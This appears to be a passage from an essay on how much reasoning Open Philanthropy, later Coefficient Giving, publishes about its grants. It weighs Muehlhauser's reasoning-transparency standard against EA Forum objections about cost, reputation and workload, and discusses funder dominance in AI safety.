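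## Outside criticism and the replies to it

Critics of the brief grant pages usually ask for more reasoning transparency, a standard that Open Philanthropy itself promoted. Luke Muehlhauser, who later worked on its AI governance grants, set out the standard in a guide Open Philanthropy published in 2017. He began by saying that readers of any analysis want to know how far it should change their minds. To judge that, they need to know how the author did the research and what shortcuts they took. They also need to know how confident the author is in each main claim, what supports it, and any biases or conflicts of interest the author has. His three main recommendations were to open with a summary that links to the later sections, show which considerations matter most, and give the confidence and support behind major claims.

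Muehlhauser held up GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes, as a model. He also called it "extreme" and thought that most analysts, including Open Philanthropy's, should not put in that much effort. Much of his advice takes only a few words to follow, such as writing "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim or mentioning that a review took less than an hour. If authors cannot share their reasoning, he thought the most transparent thing to do was to say so.

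His examples were mostly research reports, so critics are extending the standard when they apply it to grants. To meet it, a grant page would need to give the main reason for choosing the recipient, the main doubt, how sure the investigator was, what evidence they had, and any ties between funder and recipient. Five or six sentences could cover this. The 450-word page on MIRI's 2017 grant comes close, while the page on Redwood's 2021 grants has none of it.

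*Limits to Legibility*, an EA Forum post, questions the standard itself, using the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A person can follow its search through possible moves one board position at a time, but the judgements of its neural network are much harder to put into words. A grant investigator's sense that a founder will succeed may be similarly hard to explain. But Muehlhauser's advice already covers this case, because the investigator can write that the decision rested on a personal impression formed over several conversations, which lets readers know how little argument there is to check.

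### Whether outsiders would find important errors

Forum users argued at length about grant pages under Grilo's post of 31 March 2024. He wanted the pages to include more than one paragraph on large grants, such as those of at least $1 million. He thought more transparency would make criticism more productive, and hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake.

MathiasKB wrote the most popular reply, which scored 140 votes to the post's 55. MathiasKB thought it a "travesty" that so many analyses stayed private, but expected publication to go badly. Someone would find factual errors in an analysis, and a commenter would call the work irresponsible and demand a response. Another user would then cite the episode as evidence that the leaders of effective altruism were incompetent. In this scenario the errors are real, but avoiding them would not be worthwhile for Open Philanthropy. MathiasKB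 had seen some of the internal analyses and thought they were pretty good.

Another user, Jason, replied that Open Philanthropy could publish much more than one paragraph without publishing its full internal analysis. He also questioned the claim about cost, arguing that finding errors could easily be worth the trouble if even a few were serious enough to change a decision or the size of a grant. He added that an error in a five-paragraph summary would be more likely to matter than one in a 30-page write-up, since the summary would contain the more important facts and conclusions.

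Jason is probably right about any single error. But a summary contains fewer claims and less of the evidence needed to check them, such as the calculations behind a result, so outsiders would find fewer errors in total.

Accounts differ on how often such criticism changes a decision. Karnofsky could hardly think of a case in which a comment from an unexpected source had changed his views. David T, another commenter, wrote that GiveWell had revised its estimates many times after public feedback and had dropped entire programmes. These accounts could both be true if GiveWell's useful critics were mostly people it already knew, but David T did not say who they were.

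Timing also limits the benefit, since a reader who found a serious error after a grant's approval could influence only a renewal or a similar grant. DPiepgrass suggested publishing small analyses of proposals before each decision so that others could help find mistakes in time. This would make criticism more useful, but it would also slow decisions and reveal which applicants Open Philanthropy turned away.

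### Trust and Wytham Abbey

MathiasKB's prediction was mainly about reputation. A user called cata thought MathiasKB placed "far too little faith in the power of the truth", because more information might lead people to judge Open Philanthropy better. Cata took GiveWell's judgement far more seriously because of its detailed spreadsheets, even though a magazine writer had recently picked them apart.

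GiveWell has kept its standing with Coefficient Giving, its largest institutional supporter. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (November 2026) called its recommendations the "gold standard" for evidence-backed, cost-effective giving in global health. But Coefficient Giving can question GiveWell's staff directly, so its confidence is weak evidence of how the public responds to published errors.

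David T contrasted GiveWell with Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that an effective altruist organisation bought as a conference venue with a grant from Open Philanthropy. People were arguing about the purchase before Open Philanthropy published even a one-paragraph summary, and David T doubted that knowing only the price had made anyone more confident in the decision. He added that people involved seemed to admit in hindsight that they should have done more research or paid more attention to outside opinion.

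The Wytham case shows that publishing little does not prevent criticism. It is weaker evidence that a longer page would have helped, since some people would object to a charity buying a manor house whatever the reasoning. Publishing the reasoning would at least have let critics dispute specifics, such as how often the organisation expected to use the building.

Two people with experience publishing grant decisions partly supported MathiasKB. Oliver Habryka, who had published his rough evaluations for the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed that critics behaved this way and asked them to be less nitpicky. Linch, of EA Funds, wondered whether communicating so much had made his organisation a more noticeable target. Their comments make the prediction more believable than an imagined scenario alone would.

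Grilo thought bad publicity was a problem for organisations with uncertain funding, but not for Open Philanthropy, whose main donor largely agreed with its strategy. Habryka's later account suggests otherwise. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises his view that Moskovitz became more concerned about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project then had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation. If he is right, secure funding does not protect staff from the effects of criticism, because the donor may respond by narrowing what he will fund. However, this is one person's account from outside the organisation.

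### Writing about hundreds of grants

Linch's main objection was practical. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the four funds at EA Funds, made about 200 grants a year. In an earlier round of only 27 grants, its managers had written fairly detailed reasoning for each. By 2024, EA Funds had two full-time employees, and Linch was more or less the only person there with the time and inclination to write for the public. He asked which of his other posts he should skip writing to free up the time.

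This objection applies less to Open Philanthropy, which had about 120 staff, according to Austin Chen of Manifund. But its grant pages were not unusually brief for the field. In Grilo's comparison, Longview Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute wrote about as much per grant, EA Funds and Founders Pledge usually wrote one sentence, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote a few words. Grilo focused on Open Philanthropy because it supplied the vast majority of the money.

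Writing more only about grants above $1 million would keep the work manageable and explain the decisions involving the most money, but readers would learn nothing about how staff handle smaller grants. For a better check on the general quality of decisions, Jason proposed writing up a random 10% or so of grants, chosen after staff had made them. Grilo guessed that this would be more than half as valuable as covering every grant. He wanted larger grants to have a higher chance of selection, but Jason worried that grantmakers would then know which decisions were likely to face scrutiny. EA Funds had already tried something similar, describing grants picked at random from several tiers of estimated cost-effectiveness.

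Explaining only a sample of the technical AI safety grants from 2025 would also shorten the write-up from the length of a book to about 9,000 words. The sample would help donors decide how far to trust the grantmakers, but it would rarely help someone who wanted to know about a particular recipient.

Publishing applications would cover every grant with even less work. David T thought that releasing sections of them would take "essentially zero additional work". Chen estimated that applications contained about 70% of the context a grantmaker had, and that at least 80% of those in effective altruism were suitable for publication. Bollard's point about candour suggests that publishing them would have drawbacks beyond the added work. Applications also give only the applicant's case, not which part persuaded the funder or what doubts remained, so they would not meet Muehlhauser's standard unless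 the investigator added a few sentences.

### One dominant funder in AI safety

The case for explaining grants is stronger in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving provides most of the money and its decisions affect many other people's plans. David T listed two benefits that apply here. Clearer criteria would spare applicants from writing proposals with little chance of success, and other donors could use the published analysis to choose organisations to support. A donor who sees a grant in a database without reasons can copy the decision but can't judge whether it was a good one.

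Public reasoning about grants has become uneven. One example is the Tarbell Center, which places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in grants since 2022, of which 89% came from Coefficient Giving. None of the page's three reviews is from Coefficient Giving; they come from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and two small backers, Marcus Abramovitch and Marius Hobbhahn.

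Abramovitch gave Tarbell $7,500 and explained why in about 150 words. He thought it had done more than anyone to increase coverage of AI, but worried that it wanted to grow too quickly and had not been very cost-effective. He admitted that he had done few calculations and said he had spoken to its director for about an hour and a half. The review includes a reason, a doubt and the evidence behind them, which is most of what Muehlhauser asked for. Abramovitch also risked less by publishing his doubts than a funder that provides 89% of an organisation's money, which could put off other donors by doing the same.

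In November 2024, Muehlhauser returned to the subject of AI grants in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), where he tried to correct a growing number of misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded and why. He wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why it turned something down were wrong. Staff often declined work they considered good, because another funder suited it better or because they had other priorities that quarter. A grant also didn't mean that they endorsed everything about the recipient. Besides Good Ventures, he added, they regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organisations working on global catastrophic risks.

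If most guesses were wrong, outsiders evidently lacked information. Longer grant pages could have corrected the belief that a grant was a full endorsement, as the 2016 MIRI page did, but they would not have explained refusals, because Open Philanthropy only had pages for grants it made.

Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had written in the post that staff regularly recommended AI policy work aimed at conservatives to "several funders", but had not named Good Ventures among them. Jason did not object to a donor having preferences, but he argued that a funder so important to a field should be open about the kinds of work it would not support, because people plan careers around this. Someone who cares about a niche that the main funder avoids might do more good by earning money to donate than by working in it.

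Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had indicated some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift. He did not think this should affect people's plans much, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, but his team had found few strong proposals. David Mathers asked which kinds of advocacy he meant, and the thread contains no answer.

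The restriction's effect depends on how much of the funding other donors can replace. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. lukeprog called this untrue, including for his own AI policy team. Habryka accepted that the share might be substantially lower for that team but stood by his estimate for the organisation as a whole. He was also confident that most readers had taken the original post to mean that Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants.

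A short public list of what each fund will not support would address much of Jason's complaint. It would reveal nothing about individual applicants, so Bollard's concern about confidential information would not apply. The list could not cover every reason for refusal, especially when staff had other priorities that quarter. In those cases, publishing rejected applications, as Linch suggested, would be more useful, though applicants would have to agree and would still not learn the funder's reasons.

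Coefficient Giving may not remain so dominant. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (September 2026) tied the field's next wave of funding to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, and in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) listed the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among the sources of funding. With more funders, a refusal from Coefficient Giving would do less damage. But many of the new donors will have little experience of choosing AI safety grants, so its reasoning would be more useful to them than to its established partners.

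### The renaming and criticism in 2026

The renaming in November 2025 prompted little discussion of transparency. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Gertler, 2025) announced the change on the EA Forum, and nearly all the comments were about the name. Several people found it nerdy or hard to remember, and others debated how to shorten it. One commenter quoted the statement that openness was no longer the centerpiece of the organisation's identity, but only as part of the explanation for the name, and nobody in the thread discussed it. Scott Alexander joked on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Coefficient Giving had found a new way to give anonymously, by building up a great reputation and then changing its name.

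This silence is weak evidence that readers did not mind losing the summaries, because Gertler's announcement did not mention that they had ended, and brief pages had been normal for years.

Little criticism from 2026 concerns the length or content of grant pages. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that combined the records of several funders. Commenters welcomed it and pointed out faulty or missing entries, but none asked for the reasons behind the grants.

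Critics outside effective altruism have mostly attacked the funders' influence. In the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged that a network of philanthropies, nonprofits and political groups had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. InfluenceWatch, a website about political donors and advocacy groups, pointed out that the renaming announcement did not mention Open Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that Tuna had formed at the end of 2024. This complaint about disclosure concerns the organisation's structure, not its grants.

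On social media, Bass (2026) argued that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could not judge Anthropic independently because Good Ventures held a large amount of Anthropic stock and funded much of the field around METR. Such a financial link is the sort of conflict of interest that Muehlhauser thought readers should know about, though it does not show that METR's findings are biased. A grant page could disclose it in a sentence, much as staff disclosed personal ties on the Future of Life Institute page in 2015.

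Explaining its strategy for funding journalists or policy groups would be riskier for Coefficient Giving than disclosing financial interests, because hostile readers could quote the explanation as evidence of a coordinated campaign. It could therefore reasonably disclose financial interests on every grant and keep some of its political reasoning private.
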